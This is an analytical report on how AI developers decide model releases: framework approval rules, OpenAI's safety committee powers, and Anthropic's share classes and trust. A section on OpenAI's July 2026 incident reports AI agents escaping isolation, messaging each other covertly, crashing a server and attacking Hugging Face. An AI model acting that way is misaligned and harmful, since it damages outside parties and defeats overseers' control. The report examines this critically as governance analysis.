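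None of these descriptions gives a council a veto over a release. Version 3.1 of the framework drops the councils that version 2.0 gave as examples of bodies that would approve a response plan. In its new one-paragraph governance section, Google states that it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities but doesn't list them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's team, criticizes the section for omitting who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) also found it unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership.

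In August, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, became the division's senior vice president as its chief changed roles, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving its AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation. The team, led by King, assesses whether Gemini models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

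Some staff feared that the move would cost the team its independence and its access to developers. King replied that the team would keep its access, computing resources and headcount, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by Quartz. Google said it made the move to bring its safety and responsibility teams together and increase their influence. Global affairs handles lobbying and public policy, and because it has to reassure governments, it has its own reasons to prefer a reassuring assessment, although there is some merit in having assessors outside the lab that builds the models.

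A month later, Google restricted access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, instead of releasing it to the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The framework allows this because the residual risk of a narrow deployment can be acceptable when the risk of a public one would not be. Outsiders can't tell from the framework whether the Launch Review forum, a council or a senior executive imposed the restriction.

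### Meta

Under its earlier framework, Meta left release decisions to an undefined "leadership team". On 8 April 2026, it replaced that framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework names two offices, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

These two officers first assign the model a risk threshold, based on what it can do before safeguards. That threshold determines which security measures and other safeguards Meta must put in place before it can consider deployment. Staff then assess the residual risk. The relevant research or product teams review that assessment, joined by a multidisciplinary group "as needed".

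Meta's text gives two different rules for the final decision. In the section on deployment, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director may ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model, so the Director could release a model alone. In the section on accountability, deployment requires "the approval of the Chief AI Officer", which gives that officer a veto. Perhaps Meta expects the Director to handle routine cases with the Chief AI Officer's general approval, but the text doesn't explain this.

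Neither passage lets the Director, who reports to the Chief AI Officer, block a model that the Chief AI Officer wants to release, so the discrepancy matters less for safety than it might seem. The Director's best chance to insist on caution comes earlier, when the two assign the risk threshold together. Meta has not published a rule for what happens if they disagree about whether a model is critical.

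Before any launch at Meta, a company-wide review must verify that staff have sufficiently mitigated the risks. An internal governance function also periodically examines risk management. Meta's board oversees "product and regulatory compliance", which is different from voting on a model. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, but every report ultimately goes to the governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, even if the complaint is that the Chief AI Officer wrongly approved a model.

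The Director, under the Chief AI Officer, is also responsible for updating the framework, and Meta mentions no separate approver for changes. Meta promises to publish a preparedness report around each frontier release, explaining why it deployed the model and how the model was recommended internally. Over time, those reports could show which reading of the approval rule Meta follows.

### Microsoft

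Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) has the same title as the document OpenAI published in May. Microsoft's staff run general benchmarks on its most advanced models during and after training to see which need closer study. Those models then receive a rating of low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. A model rated high or critical needs stronger safeguards, and staff evaluate it again once those are in place. If Microsoft can't reduce a risk sufficiently, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can.

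The ratings go to the "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme "(or their delegates)", together with a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation must make the case that:

- safeguards have brought the model down to low or medium risk;
- its marginal benefits outweigh the residual risk;
- the safeguards and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy deployment.

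The officers or their delegates make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find the model's full capabilities, so they have to at least question the evidence. Under the written policy, they cannot approve a model that is still rated high or critical, however useful it is. Whoever assigns the second rating therefore has considerable power over the release, and Microsoft doesn't name that person or team.

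Microsoft sets no minimum rank for a delegate, so the approval could come from a senior executive or from a manager several levels down. The framework also doesn't specify the number of Executive Officers or what happens if they disagree.

Microsoft partly separates developers from reviewers. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve outside evaluators, and the framework is subject to independent internal audit and "board oversight", though the directors have no stated vote on a release. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* also mentions a central process for verifying before release that teams have addressed the risks. The Chief Responsible AI Officer must review changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them, which may or may not include the power to reject them. Microsoft publishes material changes within 30 days.

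### Amazon and xAI

Under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, as quoted by METR, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a critical threshold. This is sensible because developers know the model best, but it leaves open who judges their work. METR also lists Amazon among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among those with conditions for halting development, which would include stopping a training run.

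SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, but xAI continued to use its own rules. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports that the company tested the model for dangerous abilities under its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which it dates to 2025. SpaceX's directors presumably have general authority over xAI, but that is not the same as a formal release approval step with a named approver.

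xAI is unusually precise about numbers. METR observes that its August 2025 framework relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most others. But xAI described its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", and added that the expected benefits of deployment may outweigh a risk that a benchmark identifies. Somebody then has to weigh the benefits against the score. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI assigned "risk owners" to particular risks but identified no body to oversee them. The institute's 2026 index found that xAI still had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and concluded that the thresholds were effectively non-binding.

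### How precisely the frameworks name a decision-maker

The table compares the five companies' rules. Amazon's row is based on METR's December 2025 summary, which records that certain provisions exist but does not describe them.

| Company | Named decision-maker | Separate reviewer | Role of the board | Who may amend the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function"; elsewhere, the Launch Review forum | Safety councils advise; legal, compliance and safety reviews | No stated vote on releases; some Alphabet directors sit on an advisory council | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates; no named approver |
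| Meta | The Chief AI Officer; in one passage, alternatively the Director of Alignment and Risk | Multidisciplinary group "as needed"; company-wide launch review | Oversees product and regulatory compliance | The Director handles updates under the Chief AI Officer |
| Microsoft | Executive Officers "(or their delegates)" | Internal audit; independent experts decide on outside testing | General oversight, no stated vote on releases | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates; no named approver |
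| Amazon | No approver in the threshold rule; the development team applies safeguards | An accountability provision | No detail in METR's summary | An update provision |
| xAI | None identified | Risk owners, but no oversight body | None identified | No named approver; xAI intends to publish updates |

If a framework doesn't name who decides, that is weak evidence that nobody does. Google's framework names no one, yet Google has a forum that approves models. Regulators may know more than the public, because signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice must keep records of key decisions about risk for at least ten years and show them to the EU's AI Office on request.

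An outsider can reasonably infer that the company is free to move the decision elsewhere without amending its public text. How strict the process is is much harder to infer, because the published rule would read the same whether an unnamed committee regularly refused models or met only after the chief executive had decided.

The companies defend flexible wording mainly on the grounds that the science is still developing. Microsoft expects to revise its framework significantly as AI and risk management develop, and prefers qualitative thresholds while understanding of the risks is "nascent and evolving". Google says its research is at an early stage and that it can't always anticipate which safeguards future models will need. It also wants to balance safety with innovation.

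These are good reasons not to fix a benchmark score or a list of safeguards years in advance, but much weaker reasons to leave out who approves a release, because a job title doesn't go out of date when a test does. Reorganisations are a better excuse, since Google might have had to rewrite a more specific framework after its changes in August and September. But the edit would have been small, and it would have told outsiders who was in charge just when they wanted to know.

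Critics object that vague wording leaves nobody accountable. The Future of Life Institute wants Google to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and submit to an independent audit. Naming an officer would not fix everything, because the institute also grades how companies identify, analyse and treat risks. Its 2026 index gave Google's safety framework a C and Meta's a C-minus, although Meta is far clearer about who decides.

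Naming the officers who must approve a release makes a breach easier to detect. If Meta released a frontier model without either officer's approval, it would have broken its own rule on any reading, and an employee or a court could establish that from the records. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google has not published a separate compliance document, so its Frontier Safety Framework is presumably the document that California's Senate Bill 53 requires it to follow. Proving that Google had skipped "the appropriate governance function" would be difficult, because the company could argue that whichever body approved the model was the appropriate one.

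## Board committees that can delay or halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of directors, can stop a release that the chief executive has approved. None of the other companies' published rules gives a board committee that power over a particular model. The SSC has formally asked for a delay at least twice. It is much less clear how the committee votes or how much it learns about a problem before the public does.

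### The SSC's first two years

OpenAI had a check on releases from outside its management before it had the SSC. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, then its main commercial partner, described a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed their most capable models, including GPT-4, before either company first deployed them. Microsoft therefore had a part in the decision, but it was building products on the same models and had its own reasons to want them released.

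OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, with the first set due in 90 days. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors leading it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). With Altman as a member, the committee could hardly have been an independent check on his decisions.

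By 16 September 2024 Altman had left the committee, and OpenAI had agreed to make it an independent oversight committee, as the committee had recommended. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Executives would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. That wording left some doubt about whether the committee could delay a release by itself.

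OpenAI also promised an integrated safety and security framework that the SSC would approve. But under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or a designee decides on changes. OpenAI may have meant a different document, or the SSC may have approved the 2025 text before publication. Either way, the framework doesn't require the SSC to approve the next version.

The committee's exact powers apparently depend on a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024 and has never published, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes lawyers and AI policy advocates, opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans and has asked OpenAI to release the resolution.

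### The agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had grounds to review the plan because under state law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

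OpenAI dropped the original plan, and in October 2025 both attorneys general allowed a revised plan to proceed with conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI set out their conditions in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main commitments. The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit and cannot move to the company. It oversees how OpenAI and its affiliates handle safety and security when they develop and deploy models. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

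If tests place a new model below the High level, the chief executive could release it under the Preparedness Framework without the safeguards that a High model needs. The SSC could still hold it back, including for reasons that have little to do with the thresholds. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns include the effects of chatbots on mental health (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). Those effects would rarely meet the framework's definition of severe harm.

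In a review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the California agreement also refers to an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. If the SSC can only halt releases, a model goes out unless the committee acts, but if its approval is necessary, the model has to wait until the committee agrees. A committee that is divided, slow or badly informed would therefore block models if its approval were required and let them through if it could only halt them. OpenAI grants the approval right in a contract it hasn't published.

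Some evidence supports the stricter reading. Kolter has referred in court to a "final review" by the committee, which suggests that at least some releases happen only after it. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch, also describes the SSC as making the final decision on new models such as Astra. However, a journalist's summary is weak evidence of what a contract requires.

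Because the SSC's authority rests on agreements with two states, OpenAI's executives can't remove it by editing a safety policy. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, so their main effect was probably to make those powers harder to take away. But the current Preparedness Framework predates the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain criticizes it for omitting the committee's power to require safeguards.

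### The duty to consider only the mission

On safety and security issues, the certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's operating company requires directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". This duty explicitly covers matters that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) acts on.

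The board would therefore have to ignore a director's argument for releasing a risky model because the company needed the revenue. But the director could easily argue instead that OpenAI needs revenue to stay at the frontier, and that humanity is better off if OpenAI gets there first. The rule limits the reasons directors may act on, and outsiders rarely see those reasons. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of how the SSC reaches important decisions.

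OpenAI also hasn't publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. Not For Private Gain regrets that the duty does not explicitly cover lobbying, for example, and has asked whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

The committee's chair must be a foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The chair may attend every meeting of that board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. As chair, Kolter can hear the commercial discussion without owing a duty to the shareholders, but he has no vote at these meetings and learns only what executives bring to the directors.

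According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could intervene if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. To help their offices monitor compliance, senior company executives must be available to meet with them at least quarterly, and members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. Neither meeting has to include the SSC as such, so its members might be absent when officials ask about a release.

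### Members and voting rule

The SSC appears to have five members. Kolter and the three other directors who sat on it in 2024 were still on the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, when the foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join both the board and the committee. The foundation didn't list the committee's full membership, so the table is based on the assumption that none of the earlier members has left it.

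| Member | Background | Seat on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | No; may observe |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; adviser at a US government AI testing centre | No; non-voting observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; former head of US Cyber Command | Yes |
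| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony Corporation | Yes |

OpenAI has not said publicly what quorum or majority the committee needs, or whether its chair can order a short delay between meetings. If three of the five votes decide, the three members who also sit on the company's board can outvote Kolter and Christiano, but if any one member can hold up a release, either of those two can do so without support from the other three.

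The overlap is even greater on the full boards. Not For Private Gain counted ten foundation directors in its September review, and all but Kolter were also directors of the company. Directors who sit on both boards owe the foundation loyalty to its mission, but in their company role they must also weigh investors' interests on most subjects. The agreements require them to attend annual training on the difference, which seems a modest remedy.

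The agreements also gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. The seat was still empty when Not For Private Gain wrote its review. OpenAI had added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they served on both boards. OpenAI appointed Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October. The scorecard calls this the bare minimum, because only two of the 11 foundation directors now do not also sit on the company's board.

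The SSC has fewer commercial ties to OpenAI or its market than the board it comes from. Not For Private Gain lists six foundation directors with such ties, and only one of them, D'Angelo, is on the committee. His tie is through Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he holds equity in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements.

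Besides its large stake in the company, the foundation holds a warrant for additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the SSC towards speed. That seems less serious than the overlap between the boards, since the proceeds would go to a charity and not to the directors, but even a director with no other ties is overseeing the charity's main asset.

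Christiano's appointment makes it harder to dismiss the committee as a group of executives' allies. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he listed slowing development as one step companies could take. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The SSC is difficult to judge by that standard because its proceedings are confidential.

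### Two formal requests for delay

When the Associated Press asked Kolter in late 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer. He addressed the committee's interventions in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. He said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

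Kolter's court testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC affects releases. He described events he had taken part in and distinguished formal requests from informal ones. The informal delays may matter more. OpenAI's leadership doesn't have to wait for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but it evidently did wait while the SSC gathered data. A director can delay a release without a formal veto by asking for another test a week before launch.

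However, Kolter's account leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. A request that executives accept is also a weaker test of the committee's power than an order they oppose. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee's authority, or because it has asked only for delays that caused little disruption. No public case has yet shown what happens when the chief executive wants to go ahead with a major launch and the SSC refuses.

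His testimony also came before the most difficult decisions of 2026, on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The SSC may have been involved in both, but OpenAI has not said so publicly.

### Who knew before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised a different problem for the SSC, because nobody was proposing to release the models involved. OpenAI was still training and testing them. The committee's mandate covers development as well as deployment, so the way OpenAI contained these models was within its responsibilities. Not For Private Gain's review gives a sequence of warnings that OpenAI staff had before the attack:

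- From 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team noticed as early as May but did not understand the significance.
- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

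The agents then got back onto the internet and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face raised the alarm. It disclosed the incident on 21 July.

By OpenAI's own account, its staff did not know about the attack while it was under way, so nobody there could have told the SSC. But employees had seen earlier warnings, including the message board, the suspicious activity and the crash, and somebody had decided to carry on. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about any of these. Either the reporting line failed, or the directors knew of the warnings and either missed the danger or judged it acceptable.

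The reporting line seems more likely to have failed. Responders who saw no need to stop an evaluation probably would not have alerted a group of part-time directors. In that case, the power to halt a release did not help, because no release was pending and no briefing was due.

OpenAI has said the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident. The committee is the natural body to do this, but what it knew beforehand is also worth investigating. By mid-September Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of them, according to Сизов.

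### The committee's sources of information

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The SSC's members are part-time directors. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

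The agreements require the company to give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this requirement. The evidence supports little more than that, because the contract for these services is not public and the committee may be using company staff or outside experts without announcing it. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by disclosing how many people work for the SSC.

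Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told the Associated Press in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. Ten months later, he and the other signatories of the review reported that they could find no staff working for the committee.

The SSC has no staff of its own, so it depends on what the company's executives and safety teams tell it. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with representatives of those teams. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the SSC and two other bodies that staff candour was now at risk. OpenAI had fired the three safety researchers the week before. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which examined the incident independently.

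They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. The letter gives only their side, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. If they are right about this effect, the committee has lost some of the people most likely to warn it about a problem that executives have missed or played down.

### OpenAI's reply and California's lawsuit

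The October 2025 agreements require OpenAI's operating company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked for the first report to explain when the SSC had used its powers, what resources it had, and what OpenAI had told it about the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. It also asked for confirmation that the committee's contractual rights would survive a planned sale of shares to the public. The report was due around the end of October 2026 but does not seem to have appeared by early December. OpenAI also does not seem to have answered the review point by point.

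California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to supervise the company. Bonta is suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

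To show how serious the danger is, the complaint quotes a sentence it attributes to "current and former employees", which also appears in Christiano's personal statement. Bonta is therefore using the words of Christiano, an SSC member, against the foundation on whose board Christiano sits.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). None of these points addresses what the SSC knew. The lawsuit may eventually reveal this, since the most specific public information about the committee so far came from testimony in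 another trial.

### Anthropic's board committee and trust

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters article on Anthropic's share offering carried by KSL. The article doesn't describe the committee's powers, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns powers over risk decisions to the board as a whole, so there is no public basis for saying these two directors can stop a release. The full board presumably can, through its authority over the chief executive.

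If the committee does have such a power, the form of the rule matters because the committee has only two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, and a majority requires both. If they disagreed, the model would be released under a rule that requires the committee to order a halt, but held back under a rule that requires the committee's approval.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has better-documented powers, although they mostly concern information. Since version 3.2 of the policy, the trustees can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. This approval is useful because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly, which gives them a chance to hear about a problem before it appears in a finished report.

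None of these three powers stops a release. Outside reviewers can criticise a Risk Report, but Anthropic's executives still make the decision. Trustees who learned of a dangerous launch a few days beforehand could only ask for a review or press the directors to intervene, unless the rule on marginal risk gave them a vote. In the same situation, OpenAI's SSC could order the company to wait.

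## Who appoints and removes the directors

Whoever elects the directors can replace one who refuses to approve a release with someone who will. They can therefore change how almost any release rule works without rewriting it. Replacing a director is too drastic for an ordinary launch, and this power matters mostly when the people in charge disagree about the company's direction.

In a company with only one class of stock, the investors who put in the most money elect the board. With separate share classes, control of the board need not depend on how much each investor put in. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also finds a precedent for Anthropic's arrangement at the New York Times. The family that controls the newspaper elects about 70% of its directors through a class of stock that isn't publicly traded, and public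 shareholders elect the rest. Anthropic also divides its board seats between two groups of voters, but neither is mainly the public.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

In November 2026, Anthropic priced its public offering of 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). The amended prospectus filed the day before, *S-1/A-3*, describes five classes of common stock, including Class A. The voting rights stated on its cover are the same as in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed on 26 October.

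| Class | Holder | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), with one share | Electing and removing the Class T directors, who fill a majority of the authorised board seats | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the co-founders, with one share | All matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
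| A | Public investors, the founders as individuals and others | The same general matters as Class F, with one vote per share | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

Shareholders never vote on whether to release a model. They vote on general matters, which include shareholder proposals and mergers that need their approval. The Class T share has no vote on these matters, so the trust can't block a merger at the shareholders' meeting, although its directors could oppose one on the board.

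The founders' 50.1% is a fixed proportion of the votes, so the number of votes it represents rises with the number of Class A shares. If the Class A shares have 499 votes between them, the Class F share has 501. If Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares, the Class F share's votes double too. Founder LLC would still have its majority if the founders sold nearly all the stock they own as individuals.

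They currently have more than 50.1% if they all vote the same way. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Class A holdings for the seven founders that total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options, worth roughly $141 billion at the offering price. The founders may vote these personal shares differently from how Founder LLC votes the Class F share.

Class N stock carries a claim on profits but no say in general votes. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, all of it in Class N. Together they have a claim on more than a quarter of the profits. If either sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A, which gives the buyer votes that the seller did not have. Those new votes would dilute the voting power of the other Class A holders but not that of the founders.

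### How seven founders cast one vote

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. As Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, any four members therefore control the outcome of a general shareholder vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote on how the share is used.

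Dario Amodei cannot direct the share by himself. Even with his sister Daniela's vote, he would need two more founders to agree. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose public offering concentrated power in Elon Musk alone. Founder LLC isn't very independent of management, though. Dario Amodei and Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, both vote in it and also approve Anthropic's Risk Reports.

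If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the split among the Class A votes, as long as enough Class A holders take part, according to Libnanews' *Antropico*, an Italian-language account of the final prospectus. For example, if one founder has left, the other six are split three to three, and 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, then 60% of the Class F votes would also count in favour. Public investors would in effect decide. Some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority, which makes deadlock on them more likely.

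### The trust's four seats

Founder LLC's 50.1% majority decides three of Anthropic's seven board seats but doesn't count in the election of the other four. The LTBT elects those four, although Zinner notes that one of them has an additional approval requirement. Four votes are a majority of the board, so on paper the trust has the stronger position.

Empty seats can undo that advantage. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who held each seat in early October, before the offering. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but had not replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. The trust's three directors could therefore only tie with the other three, and Anthropic's charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties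 unless he had a conflict of interest. For several months, he could probably have won a divided vote on a release policy, though presumably not one on his own dismissal.

The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote to one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. They must give advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, KSL reports. She can therefore argue against a candidate before the trustees vote, but she cannot veto one.

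This selection method keeps investors and executives from filling the trust with allies. It also means nobody outside the trust routinely checks whether the trustees are doing their job. Passive trustees could reappoint themselves for years.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can act against the chief executive only through the directors it chooses. Directors owe duties to the company and its public purpose, and do not have to follow the trustees' instructions. The trustees can choose people whose judgment they trust, but if a director later disagrees with them about a particular model, the trustees' remedy is to find another director.

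According to loops, Anthropic's pre-offering charter required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. This notice would give the trustees time to press the board before a sale closed.

### Overriding the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company justified these provisions by saying the arrangement was experimental. Without them, shareholders would have no remedy if the trustees turned out to be incompetent or someone gained improper influence over them.

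The charter that loops examined in October 2026 looks much more protective of the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The charter also referred to an unpublished voting agreement, which might restrict how the trust chooses directors.

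The structure that took effect with the offering gave employees votes. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) cited a report by The Information that employees would receive stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, the founders' 50.1% is not enough to overrule the trust by itself, and the employees' Class E votes protect the trust as long as the employees side with it.

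This makes the trust considerably weaker than its four seats suggest. It can win a conflict with the founders only if a good part of the workforce agrees with it, or at least doesn't want to remove it. That may be a reasonable safeguard against a rogue group of trustees, and many of Anthropic's employees joined because they worry about AI. But employees also own stock, or hope to, and the trust would most need its independence when stopping a release would be expensive for shareholders.

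### What happens as founders leave

Libnanews reports that a transition begins once only three eligible founders have remained for 90 consecutive days, and that 450 days later Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The founders' control would therefore last about 18 months after the number of eligible founders fell to three. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. Before the filing, The Information reported that the arrangement would last as long as three founders kept a minimum number of shares.

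After that, Class A holders would decide general matters and elect the three remaining directors, while the trust would keep its four seats. KSL adds that the board would divide into three similarly sized groups with three-year terms. In an ordinary company, this slows a hostile buyer, who has to win elections in more than one year to take control. At Anthropic, even a buyer with every Class A share could not win a majority of the board while the trust kept its rights.

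Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, but objects that it seems designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, along with national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees don't need to know how to evaluate a model to choose good directors, but some trustee or director has to recognise when the executives' assessment of a model is wrong.

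Anthropic has also planned for the end of the Class T share. According to KSL, even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But no independent body would be choosing people to carry out that duty.

Anthropic justifies giving the founders so much power by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warned investors that their interests may differ from those of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders, and that the structure could make it harder to remove directors or complete an unwanted takeover, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Someone worried that shareholders would push for faster releases would see this insulation from investors as the purpose of the structure, but it gives no protection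 if the founders themselves want to go faster.

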